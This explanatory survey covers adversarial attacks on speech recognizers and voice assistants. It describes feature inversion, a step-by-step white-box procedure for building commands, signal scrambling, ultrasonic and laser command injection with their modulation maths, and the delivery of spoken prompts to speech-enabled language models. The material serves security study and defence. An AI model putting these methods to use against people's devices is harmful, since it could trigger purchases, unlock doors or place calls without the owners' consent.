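# Adversarial examples against speech recognition and audio classifiers

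## How machines process sound and where an attacker can interfere

An audio adversarial example is a recording altered so that a machine misinterprets it, while listeners hear nothing unusual, or at least do not hear what the machine outputs. The idea comes from research on images, where tiny changes to pixels can make a classifier mislabel a photograph. The main target in audio is automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text for voice assistants, dictation and captions. Systems that identify who is speaking work in much the same way up to their last stage.

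The attacker usually starts with an ordinary recording, x, and adds a second signal, the perturbation δ, so the machine receives x + δ. How much a quiet δ can change depends on the processing between the microphone and the transcript, so it helps to follow one second of speech through a recognizer.

### From sound wave to features

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage. A converter then measures the voltage, usually 16,000 times a second, and rounds each measurement (a sample) to a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so this rate covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Telephone lines carry only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so 8,000 samples a second is enough for them, according to the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*. Many systems then filter out noise and use a voice activity detector to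 discard stretches without speech.

Speech changes too quickly for a single analysis of the whole second. The recognizer therefore cuts it into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. Each frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next, and the second yields about 100 frames. For each frame of N samples, the discrete Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency:

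X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

The magnitude of the complex number X[k] is the strength of frequency number k. The angle of X[k] is the phase, the point in its cycle where that wave starts. Recognizers generally keep the magnitude and drop the phase. In the system that *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017) examines, a 20-millisecond frame of 320 samples becomes 161 frequency values.

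Human hearing separates low pitches more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this with the formula mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700). The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz covers about 15. A bank of filters, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, adds up the energy in each band, and the recognizer takes the logarithm of each total. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's recognizer Whisper with 80 bands; later versions have 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025). With 80 bands, the 16,000 samples become a grid of about 100 by 80 numbers. Older systems apply one more transform to produce mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact set of numbers with little correlation between them.

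Feature extraction discards information, so many different waveforms give nearly the same features. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker can search among those waveforms for one that people cannot understand. Feature extraction is also differentiable, so an attacker can use backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight in a neural network affects the error during training. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) held the weights fixed and ran backpropagation through the feature extraction to the waveform. This computes whether raising or lowering each sample of the waveform brings the output closer to the one the attacker wants.

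### Three designs of recognizer

Kaldi, an open-source toolkit popular with researchers, uses the hybrid design, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. The Markov model treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, each standing for part of a speech sound in its context. The network estimates the probability of every state in every frame. The system then searches a large graph for the most likely word sequence. This graph is built from a pronunciation dictionary, a grammar and the permitted transitions between states. Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi too, which made the toolkit a more interesting target than its academic origin suggests.

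The original *Deep Speech* (2014) maps spectrograms to English text without the phonetic states, using a recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes the output at each time step as a probability for each character and for a special blank symbol. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's implementation, DeepSpeech, which processes 50 frames per second. It therefore turns our second of speech into 50 probability distributions, each over 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space and the blank.

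To get text, the software picks a symbol for each frame, merges repeats and deletes blanks. If a hyphen stands for the blank, "kke-t-tlle" becomes "kettle". Without the blank between the two t's, the merging step would leave "ketle". Many symbol strings reduce to the same word, and such models are trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which adds up the probabilities of all of them. The frame rate also limits the attacker to at most 50 characters per second of audio.

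Lingvo and Whisper are encoder-decoder models. The encoder turns the whole grid of features into a sequence of internal vectors. The decoder produces the transcript one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time, weighting the encoder's vectors at each step to draw on the relevant stretch of sound. The probability of a transcript y₁, …, yₘ given the audio X is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X). Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early error can affect everything that follows. Frame-by-frame models largely avoid this problem.

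Whisper always processes 30 seconds at a time and pads shorter recordings with silence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Automatic Speech Recognition* that a convolutional layer halves the 3,000 input frames to 1,500, which leaves 50 positions for our one second. The decoder also handles tokens for the language, the absence of speech and the task (transcription or translation), so an attacker can disturb these as well as the words.

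According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025), end-to-end models, which convert features to text in one network, now dominate the field. For live transcription, products often use a variant called the recurrent neural network transducer, which adds a memory of earlier output to frame-by-frame prediction. A successful attack on Kaldi or the 2018 DeepSpeech is good evidence that speech recognizers can be attacked in principle, but weaker evidence that the attack would work on a given product today.

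### Greedy and beam-search decoding

All of these networks output probabilities, which a decoder then turns into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol at each step, which is fast but can miss the most likely text. Suppose a CTC model processes two frames and, in each, gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, which have a combined probability of 0.36, and outputs nothing. But "aa" (0.16), "a-" (0.24) and "-a" (0.24), where "-" is the blank, all reduce to "a". Their probabilities add up to 0.64, so "a" is the more likely text.

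Beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step and, for CTC models, adds up the probabilities of strings that lead to the same text. It can also add a score from a separate language model, with an adjustable weight, so that a common phrase ranks above a nonsensical one that sounds similar. The choice of decoder also affects attacks. Carlini and Wagner fine-tuned one set of adversarial examples for greedy decoding, and beam search often produced transcripts that were close to the chosen phrase but not identical.

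### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know and how they can deliver the sound. C denotes the complete path from waveform to text. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = t, where t is a transcript the attacker chose in advance. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong output. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses both goals in terms of the model's loss L, which is small when the output fits a given transcript. A targeted attacker looks for a δ that minimizes L for t, while an untargeted attacker looks for one that maximizes L for the correct transcript. Both must keep the size of δ under a limit ε.

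Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on speech recognition mostly uninteresting, because an attacker gains little by turning "sentence" into "sentense". That seems right for voice commands, but it is less convincing when the aim is to keep a conversation out of a searchable transcript. In that case, the useful measure is how much of the text the attack ruins. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target word. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, that changing "lock" to "clock" may be easier than changing it to "open".

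In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the final text. Abdullah and colleagues add grey-box access, where the attacker knows some of the components, and no-box access. Their example of no-box access is a caller who wants to defeat a telephone surveillance system but never sees its output.

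Papers use the term "black-box" inconsistently. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) calls its attack black-box although the attacker never queries the target while computing the example. The attacker instead uses a surrogate, a public model they can inspect, and relies on transfer, meaning that the example also works on the target. An attacker who can make thousands of queries is in a very different position from one who can make none, so a "black-box" result should be reported with the number of queries.

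How the audio reaches the model matters at least as much. In a digital attack, which *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) calls "over-the-line", the file goes straight to the model. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone records it. Telephone networks and MP3 compression fall between the two, since both discard part of the signal and may discard the perturbation with it.

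Chen and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the pipeline they exploit. In the air, a malicious sound can mix with a legitimate voice. At the microphone, ultrasound or laser light can produce an electrical signal that the rest of the system treats as speech. Feature extraction lets through sounds that people take for noise. Adversarial perturbations in the strict sense target the neural network. At the language stage, attackers can exploit words that sound alike.

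### Measuring loudness, errors and success

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses how much stronger the recording is than the perturbation, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(A_x / A_δ)

Here A is the root-mean-square amplitude, a kind of average size of the samples. If the speech has an amplitude of 1,000 and the perturbation 50, the ratio is 20 and the SNR is 26 dB. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech.

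Carlini and Wagner used a different measure, which compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the speech. Their basic attack averaged −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the speech's peak (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). If the loudest speech sample is 10,000, no sample changes by more than about 280. They compare the −31 dB difference to the one between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

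A perturbation with a peak ratio of −31 dB can have an SNR well below 31 dB, because speech has high peaks and many quiet moments, while a perturbation can be a steady hiss. If the same speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000 and the hiss 140, the SNR is only about 17 dB. Neither number determines whether people notice the perturbation. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that listeners can hear the quiet perturbations from the 2018 attack.

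For transcripts the standard measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = 100% × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

Suppose someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the system outputs "turn on the chicken light please". The output has two substitutions and one insertion against five reference words, so the word error rate (WER) is 60%. Insertions can push the WER above 100%. If the reference is "stop" and the output is "start the car", the WER is 300%.

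A word error rate (WER) measured after an attack means little without the WER for the unaltered audio. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of 1.4% for clean audiobook speech and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, so a WER of 30% after an attack would be a large increase for the audiobooks but a small one for the dinner parties. WER also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors. When Radford and colleagues standardized the text, Whisper's WER fell by up to 50% on several datasets.

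The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. (Many papers confusingly abbreviate "attack success rate" to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition.) The usual test for targeted attacks is strict. Carlini and Wagner tested ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings and counted a success only when the output matched the phrase exactly. By that rule, an attack that gets nine words of a ten-word command right fails, even though a voice assistant might well act on the result.

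### How audio differs from images

Much of the method comes from work on images, but several things change when the input is sound.

- An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A recognizer outputs a sequence, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, so the attacker needs a loss that scores a whole phrase.
- Image classifiers mostly work on raw pixels. In audio, hand-designed feature extraction often lies between the waveform and the network. Abdullah and colleagues observe that attacks on this step depend less on the particular model behind it.
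- A cap on the largest change to any pixel usually keeps a picture looking the same. The equivalent cap on samples is a poor guide to hearing, because a loud sound can mask a quieter one at a nearby frequency.
- Speech unfolds in time, and recognizers use context. A perturbation has to work across all the frames together, and in recurrent networks the gradients can shrink to almost nothing or blow up on the way back through many steps.
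- Rooms distort sound. With r for the room impulse response, the echo pattern between one loudspeaker position and one microphone position, the microphone receives roughly (x + δ) ∗ r. The ∗ stands for convolution, which adds delayed and weakened copies of the signal to itself, so a perturbation that depends on exact sample values may not survive the trip.

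## Voice commands that people hear as noise

The simplest way to give someone else's voice assistant a command is to say it aloud. In January 2017, according to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, a San Diego television station reported that a six-year-old had accidentally ordered a doll's house through the family's Amazon Echo. The presenter repeated "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, and viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order one. Burger King then triggered voice assistants deliberately with an advert, described in Kell (2017), *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, in which an employee looks into the camera and says "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?"

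A Burger King advert asked Google Home speakers a question about a burger, and they answered by reading out Wikipedia's article on it. Someone promptly edited the article to list cyanide among the ingredients, as Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023) recount in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*. Google soon stopped the advert from triggering its speakers, although owners could still ask the same question, according to *Burger King ad triggers Google Home devices*.

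In these cases, the speech recognizers correctly transcribed what the television played. The devices lacked authentication, meaning they did not check whether the speaker was entitled to give commands, so a more accurate recognizer would have responded too. Requiring a PIN for purchases would have helped in the doll's house case.

People in the room can hear a spoken command and cancel it, so the earliest targeted attacks on speech recognition aimed to produce sounds that a machine transcribes as a command but people hear as noise. These attacks synthesized a new, plainly audible sound instead of adding a quiet perturbation to a recording. How well the command is hidden therefore depends on how many people understand it, and the signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure of that.

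### Rebuilding speech from its features

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) exploits the information lost in feature extraction. (The title is a phrase that Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often mistook for "OK Google".) The attack computes the compact MFCC features of a spoken command, then runs the calculation backwards to get a waveform. The inversion fills in the missing detail with noise. The resulting sound roughly preserves the features a recognizer uses but loses much of what people rely on to understand speech.

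How much detail is lost depends on the length of the frames, the step between them, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients. The attacker adjusts these settings by trial and error, making the features finer if the recognizer fails on the result and coarser if a human listener understands it. This tuning happens before the attack and requires no knowledge of the model that processes the features.

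Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidate commands, and paid online workers helped narrow them down. Every command they chose worked on an Android phone 30 cm from the loudspeakers in a quiet room. To measure human understanding, Vaidya and colleagues counted the speech sounds that a listener got wrong, added or left out, and divided by the number of sounds in the phrase. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. For the altered version, the median score was 1, meaning as many errors as sounds. Transcriptions included "cookie coo coo", "hockey cocoa" and "i hate you all".

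Longer and more predictable commands were easier to make out. Many workers still wrote down the number 1234567890 correctly, and more of them guessed facebook.com than xkcd.com, a less famous site.

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the attack under harder conditions, with two phones about three metres from the loudspeakers and recorded crowd noise in the background. Four of the paper's authors judged whether each worker's transcription had the same meaning as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard.

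| Command | Phones, clear speech | Phones, altered | Listeners, clear speech | Listeners, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The results differed greatly between commands, which the averages don't show. The altered "OK Google" was close to what an attacker would want, but "Call 911" failed completely. Phones recognized the altered version less often than the original, and people understood it slightly more often. The researchers had believed this version was unintelligible. One explanation they offer is that Americans know the phrase too well to miss it. Without "Call 911", the phones recognized 70% of the altered commands and listeners understood 24%. An attacker could avoid such failures by testing candidates on more strangers,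 but 24% is still high for commands that are supposed to be hidden.

### Building a sound for a known recognizer

The same paper also describes a white-box attack on the open-source recognizer CMU Sphinx. Like Kaldi, Sphinx uses a hidden Markov model, but it scores each state with eight Gaussians instead of a neural network. These are bell-shaped distributions centred on typical features for that part of a speech sound. Each frame's features are 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs, their rates of change, and the rates at which those change.

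At first Carlini and colleagues used gradient descent, a search that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that reduces an error, to invert the MFCCs of a spoken command. This worked no better than the black-box attack. They then dropped the spoken command altogether and aimed for the recognizer's internal states, which leaves far more freedom in the choice of sound. The improved attack builds the sound one frame at a time:

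1. Look up the speech sounds of the phrase in the recognizer's dictionary and list the states that represent them.
2. For the next state, take the centre of each of the eight Gaussians as a possible target.
3. Compute the 13 coefficients that bring all 39 numbers as close as possible to each target, given the frames so far. Keep the target with the best score.
4. Search for a sound with those coefficients. Frames overlap, so the previous frame already fixes 250 of the 410 samples, s, and the search chooses the remaining 160, x, to minimize ‖MFCC(s, x) − t‖², where t stands for the 13 target coefficients.
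5. Measure the coefficients of the sound actually found, so that later frames can compensate for any miss, and move on.

Step 3 is a least-squares problem, which has an exact solution. In principle one could solve it for the whole phrase at once, but Sphinx keeps only the 100 best candidates as it goes, so it might discard the best overall solution because of a weak beginning.

The attack also shortens each speech sound to about four frames, whereas a sound in normal speech may last a dozen. The number of times a state repeats has little effect on the Markov model's result, but people rely on the length of sounds to understand speech.

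The resulting files worked when the researchers fed them directly to Sphinx but failed when played through a loudspeaker. Gradient descent tends to produce sharp spikes that a loudspeaker membrane cannot follow. Penalizing these spikes helped, but not enough, so the researchers made loudspeaker playback part of the search. They played each sound, recorded it, measured how far its coefficients had shifted, and moved the target by that difference, repeating the process 50 times. The command "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours to compute and lasts about one second.

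"Hidden Voice Commands" tested white-box commands, which are designed with full knowledge of the recognizer, on the speech recognizer Sphinx. Sphinx recognized a command in 82 of 100 plays. Online workers produced 377 transcriptions of the white-box commands, and only one had the right meaning, compared with 74% of their transcriptions of ordinary speech. In another test, people were asked to transcribe a recording in which an altered phrase came between two clearly spoken ones. Only 24% tried to transcribe the altered phrase.

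The gap is much wider than in the black-box attack, but the conditions were very favourable. The 82% comes from a single command, played half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room, through the same loudspeaker that was used when computing the command. The workers listened on their own equipment, so the human and machine figures come from different acoustic conditions. Sphinx was also already a traditional design in 2016, and the paper left neural networks to future work.

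### What listeners can still make out

Transcribing an unfamiliar phrase is hard, and people can fail at it while still understanding much of what they hear. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) used the white-box code to make new clips, and listeners who heard a clip once transcribed it correctly in only 0.6% of attempts. But they also ran five experiments with easier tasks, in which listeners chose between two answers and guessing would be right half the time.

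People heard an altered phrase and the same clip played backwards, and correctly identified which one contained speech 70.6% of the time. With the original clips from 2016, they were right 68.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 62.2% when they had only one clip to judge. People also picked the right last word for phrases such as "It is no use crying over spilled" in 67.6% of trials, and the right answer to spoken arithmetic problems such as "six minus two" in 64.6%.

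The sums are the best test of comprehension, because mishearing a single number usually spoils the answer. But people would score 64.6% if they solved about 29% of the problems and guessed the rest. "Unintelligible" was too strong a word for these sounds, though listeners did miss most of the content. The instructions also told participants that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips. An unsuspecting listener has no such hint, so these results apply better to people who already suspect a hidden message.

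### Scrambling speech without gradients

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, went back to recordings of ordinary commands and altered them with basic signal processing. They needed no gradients and no feature inversion. Each of their four alterations affects something that matters more to people than to recognizers:

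- **Time-domain inversion** cuts the recording into very short windows and reverses the samples in each. Reversal leaves the magnitude of every frequency in the window unchanged. The samples 1, 2, 3, 4 and the samples 4, 3, 2, 1 both give the magnitudes 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. The joins between windows become abrupt, however, and people hear abrupt changes as noise.
- **Random phase generation** keeps the magnitude of each frequency and picks a new phase at random. If the Fourier transform gives a + bi, any other pair with the same √(a² + b²) will do.
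- **High-frequency addition** adds loud tones above the range that recognizers use. A filter removes them before feature extraction, while people hear them on top of the speech.
- **Time scaling** speeds the command up to near the point where the recognizer would fail.

Time-domain inversion preserves the magnitudes exactly only if the reversed window coincides with the recognizer's own frame. The attacker's windows were much shorter than the frames and did not line up with them, so the features changed somewhat. The recognizers tolerated these changes, but every system failed when the windows were shorter than a certain length. Random phases worked less often, probably because the attacker has to guess how the recognizer sets up its Fourier transform.

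Abdullah and colleagues tested 12 systems, seven of them commercial. Ten transcribed speech and two recognized speakers. They report a 100% success rate, meaning that for every phrase, at least one of the altered versions they tried worked. Finding one took fewer than ten queries on the commercial services. In one batch of 20 versions per phrase, about 80% of the versions worked.

They also played the most distorted versions of four commands through a loudspeaker about 30 cm from a microphone. Google's and Bing's services transcribed all four correctly, IBM's and Houndify's each transcribed three, and Wit.ai's transcribed two. A Kaldi model with a neural network failed on all four at first but got them right with milder distortion. This attack is far more practical than one that needs 32 hours of computation for one phrase and one loudspeaker.

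The paper has no listener test, however. Abdullah and colleagues argue that a small survey would add little to established research on hearing, and they criticize the online tests of 2016 for not controlling the listeners' age, first language or headphones. These are fair complaints about precision, but they do not justify leaving out the measurement. Research on hearing can explain why reversed windows sound rough, but not how many people would still make out "open the door". Lepori and Firestone remark that these clips sound speechlike, and Abdullah and colleagues withhold the texts on their page of audio samples because the clips become understandable once one knows the words. So there is good evidence that many recognizers accept such sounds, but very little on how well the sounds hide the command.

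### When an audible command goes unnoticed

Hidden commands of this kind have to be loud. Recognizers discard faint sounds and frequencies outside the range of speech, so Vaidya and colleagues did not try to make theirs inaudible. They assumed that the owner was not using the device at that moment and would ignore an odd electronic noise. In their main scenario, a lift's loudspeaker plays a burst of noise that makes a phone in a passenger's pocket send a text message to a premium-rate number. The passenger has no reason to connect the noise with the message. A sound hidden in a popular video would reach many devices at once, so the attacker could tolerate a low success rate and some suspicious owners.

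This is plausible, but none of these studies played the sounds to people who were busy with something else. The online workers listened closely and earned a small bonus for correct answers, so an unsuspecting owner would probably understand less than they did.

An owner who is paying attention may notice the attack. In the tests with crowd noise, the commands measured about 88 decibels next to the phones, which is hard to overlook in a living room. The phones missed 40% of them, so an attacker might have to repeat the noise. A successful command also tends to be noticeable because the screen lights up or the assistant answers aloud. An attacker can drown out the answer with more noise, but that is also suspicious. The owner can become suspicious and switch the device off without understanding the command. Later attacks try to avoid notice by moving the command into ultrasound or hiding it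 in a song.

Hidden commands exploit both the difference between human and machine hearing and the lack of authentication that the Burger King advert exploited. Checking the speaker's voice would stop a command made from a stranger's recording, but not necessarily one made from the device owner's. When Abdullah and colleagues scrambled recordings of people enrolled in Microsoft's speaker recognition services, the services still accepted the scrambled audio as the original speaker's voice.

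## Inaudible commands through ultrasound and light

A garbled command still makes a noise that the owner may notice. Ultrasound avoids this problem because it is above the human hearing limit of about 20,000 Hz (20 kHz). A voice assistant filters out ultrasound before digitizing the signal, but its microphone and amplifier distort loud ultrasound before it reaches the filter, and the distortion can contain ordinary speech.

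### How speech appears inside the microphone

The output of a perfect microphone would be proportional to the sound that reaches it. Real microphones deviate slightly from this, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, model the deviation with a squared term:

s_out = A·s_in + B·s_in²

B is small, so the squared term only matters when the input is strong. To exploit it, the attacker varies the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, in step with the speech signal m(t). AM radio works the same way. If f_c is the frequency of the carrier, the loudspeaker plays

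s_in = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πf_c t)

The term A·s_in contains only ultrasound, so the filter removes it. For the squared term, the identity cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ gives

B·s_in² = (B/2)(1 + m)² + (B/2)(1 + m)² · cos(4πf_c t)

The second part lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the filter removes that too. Expanding the first part shows what the device records:

s_low = B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)²

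The constant B/2 is not a sound. The middle term is the original speech, and the last is a distortion of it.

Suppose the "speech" is a pure 2 kHz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz. The loudspeaker then emits tones at 23, 25 and 27 kHz. Squaring produces their sums and differences. The sums lie between 46 and 54 kHz, so the filter removes them. The differences are 2 kHz (25 − 23 and 27 − 25) and 4 kHz (27 − 23). The recording contains a 2 kHz tone of amplitude B and a 4 kHz tone of amplitude B/4, which is 12 dB weaker. Nobody in the room can hear either tone, because both arise inside the microphone.

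The squaring also makes the attack sensitive to the ultrasound's amplitude. If the amplitude at the microphone halves, the recovered speech is only a quarter as strong.

Zhang and colleagues checked the effect with a 2 kHz tone on a 20 kHz carrier and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both types of microphone they tried. They also compared the MFCC features of a recorded "Hey" with those of the original. The difference score was 3.1 when a phone played the word aloud and 7.6 when ultrasound carried it. Speech recognizers typically accept scores below 8, so the injected word was still usable.

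As with the Burger King advert, the recognizer makes no mistake in such an attack. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, class this as signal injection, in which the attacker creates a mismatch between the physical quantity a sensor is supposed to measure and its digital output. Cryptography can protect that output afterwards, but it can't authenticate the measurement. Adversarial perturbations instead exploit errors in the model, so training the model to resist them would not protect against a clear command that arrives by ultrasound.

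### How far the commands reach

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. They injected commands into nearly all of them, counting an attempt as successful only if the system recognized every word correctly. Among other things, they started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi.

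The maximum attack distance ranged from 2 cm to 175 cm. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 cm and an Amazon Echo from 165 cm, but an iPhone 7 Plus only from 18 cm and an iPhone 6s from 4 cm. The three iPhones all ran Siri, so most of the variation probably comes from their microphones and amplifiers. The test conditions were also favourable, with the loudspeaker pointed straight at the microphone in a quiet office and the ultrasound measuring 125 dB at 10 cm.

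Background noise reduced recognition more for longer commands. An Apple Watch recognized "Turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. It still recognized "Hey Siri" 90% of the time with street noise.

Siri checks whether the wake phrase is in the device owner's voice, and an inaudible wake phrase has to pass the same check. In 2017 the check was weak. When Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices activated it. Once active, Siri accepted commands in any voice.

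In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) achieved a somewhat longer range in a closed meeting room. An Android phone carried out all 50 commands sent from 3 metres, and an Amazon Echo carried out 40 of 50 sent from 2 metres. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone.

Their measurements also show that power must increase faster than range. Raising the loudspeaker's power from 9.2 to 23.7 watts, a factor of 2.6, extended the range on the phone from 2.2 to 3.5 metres, a factor of 1.6. That is about the square root of 2.6, as expected if the sound's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance. At this rate, an attack from 10 metres would take about 190 watts, before accounting for the ultrasound that the air absorbs.

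More power also makes the command audible to everyone nearby, because loudspeakers have a squared term too, which at high volume turns part of the ultrasound into audible speech. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, solved this by splitting the signal between loudspeakers. One plays only the carrier, cos(2πf_c t), and squaring that gives no audible sound. Another plays m(t)·cos(2πf_c t), and squaring that gives an audible m² but no m. The victim's microphone receives both signals and squares their sum, which produces m.

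The m² sound is garbled but still audible at high power. Roy and colleagues therefore split the speech into narrow frequency bands and played them through separate loudspeakers. The frequencies within a narrow band differ only slightly, so the leaked sound falls mostly below 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor. They used optimization to choose band edges that kept the total leak as far below the threshold of hearing as possible. Splitting the speech reduced the leak from nearly 5 dB above the threshold to 5 to 10 dB below it.

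Wake words played through an array of 61 small loudspeakers, using only 6 watts, worked half the time at an average distance of 24 feet (7.3 metres). The greatest distances were 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for Samsung's assistant. These distances make an attack from outside a house conceivable. The array worked through open windows but failed when the doors and windows were closed. Roy and colleagues suspect that more power would help, but they did not test this.

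### Through a table, an ordinary loudspeaker or a window

Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small transducer to the underside of a table and sent ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The waves spread in all directions, so the phone's orientation and other objects on the table did not matter. Different frequencies travel through a tabletop at different speeds, which can smear the signal, so Yan and colleagues used a narrow frequency band and a type of wave that mainly moves the surface up and down.

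The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and through three of four table materials: metal, glass and medium-density fibreboard. On a metal table it reached 30 feet, the length of the longest table available.

Yan and colleagues also found a way to hear the assistant's replies. Their first injected command turned down the phone's volume, and a microphone hidden under the table then recorded the quiet responses. They used this setup to have a phone read out a passcode from a text message and to hold a fraudulent phone call in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. These attacks need more preparation than one from across a room. The attacker has to plant the equipment and wait until the phone lies unused on that table. If the assistant checks for the owner's voice, the attacker also needs a convincing imitation.

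All these methods need special ultrasonic hardware near the victim. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, used loudspeakers the victim already owns. Ordinary loudspeakers can play frequencies up to about 22 kHz, and most adults hear little above 16 kHz, which leaves a band about 6 kHz wide. Amplitude modulation needs twice that width because it places a copy of the speech on each side of the carrier. Xia and colleagues transmitted only one copy. In the earlier example, this would leave 25 and 27 kHz, which still differ by 2 kHz.

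An attacker could hide such a signal in an app, a website or a video. Xia and colleagues tested 17 devices. The attack worked on 16 of them when another device played the sound, and on ten when the target device played it itself. A command played by the target device has to be very short, because assistants mute or turn down their own loudspeaker about a second after the wake word. The assistant's spoken reply can also give the attack away, and when the attack came from the device's own loudspeaker, the researchers could silence the reply on only three iPhones.

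How far apart two devices could be for the attack to work depended on the loudspeaker. The table gives the greatest distance at which Xia and colleagues reported that at least 80% of attempts worked.

| Loudspeaker | iPhone XR | Google Pixel 3 | Echo Dot (first generation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm |
| MacBook Pro | 9 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| Samsung television | 35 cm | 120 cm | 350 cm |

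A phone can attack another phone only if the two almost touch, while a television could reach a smart speaker across a room. MP3 compression is another obstacle because it discards much of the sound above 16 kHz. The attack on Siri always failed in that format, although it still worked on the other assistants. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people can hear these frequencies.

Most of these tests used devices that are now several years old, but the underlying effect persists. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers to deliver spoken prompts to commercial language models that accept speech.

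*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) showed that microphones often respond to light as if it were sound. The attacker makes a laser's brightness follow the speech signal, and the microphone's output follows the brightness. Unlike the ultrasonic attacks, this method needs no carrier or squared term. The researchers aimed at a device from the other end of a 110-metre corridor, much further than any of the ultrasonic attacks reached through air.

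According to the *Light Commands* website, the attack also worked through glass windows, which had stopped the ultrasonic array. The researchers used it to open a front door's smart lock and to unlock and start vehicles. A later summary of *Light Commands* reports more than 17 vulnerable systems and suggests that several effects combine, some electrical and some caused by sound that the light produces in the microphone. The main limitation is that the beam has to reach the microphone's small opening, so the attacker needs a clear line of sight and a steady mount.

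### Changing what the user says

All of these attacks deliver a complete command, so they work best when nobody is talking. If the owner is speaking, the microphone records both voices, and the recognizer may transcribe a mixture. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) describes an attack that makes use of the owner's speech. It sends a perturbation through the ultrasonic channel instead of a command. The perturbation mixes with the owner's live words inside the microphone, and the recognizer mistranscribes the combination.

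The researchers demonstrated several versions of the attack. One perturbation changes short commands, and another mutes the user's speech so that the recognizer misses it. For longer commands, they combined the two by altering the transcript and muting the rest. Because the attacker does not know in advance what the user will say, the researchers used universal perturbations, each of which works on many different recordings.

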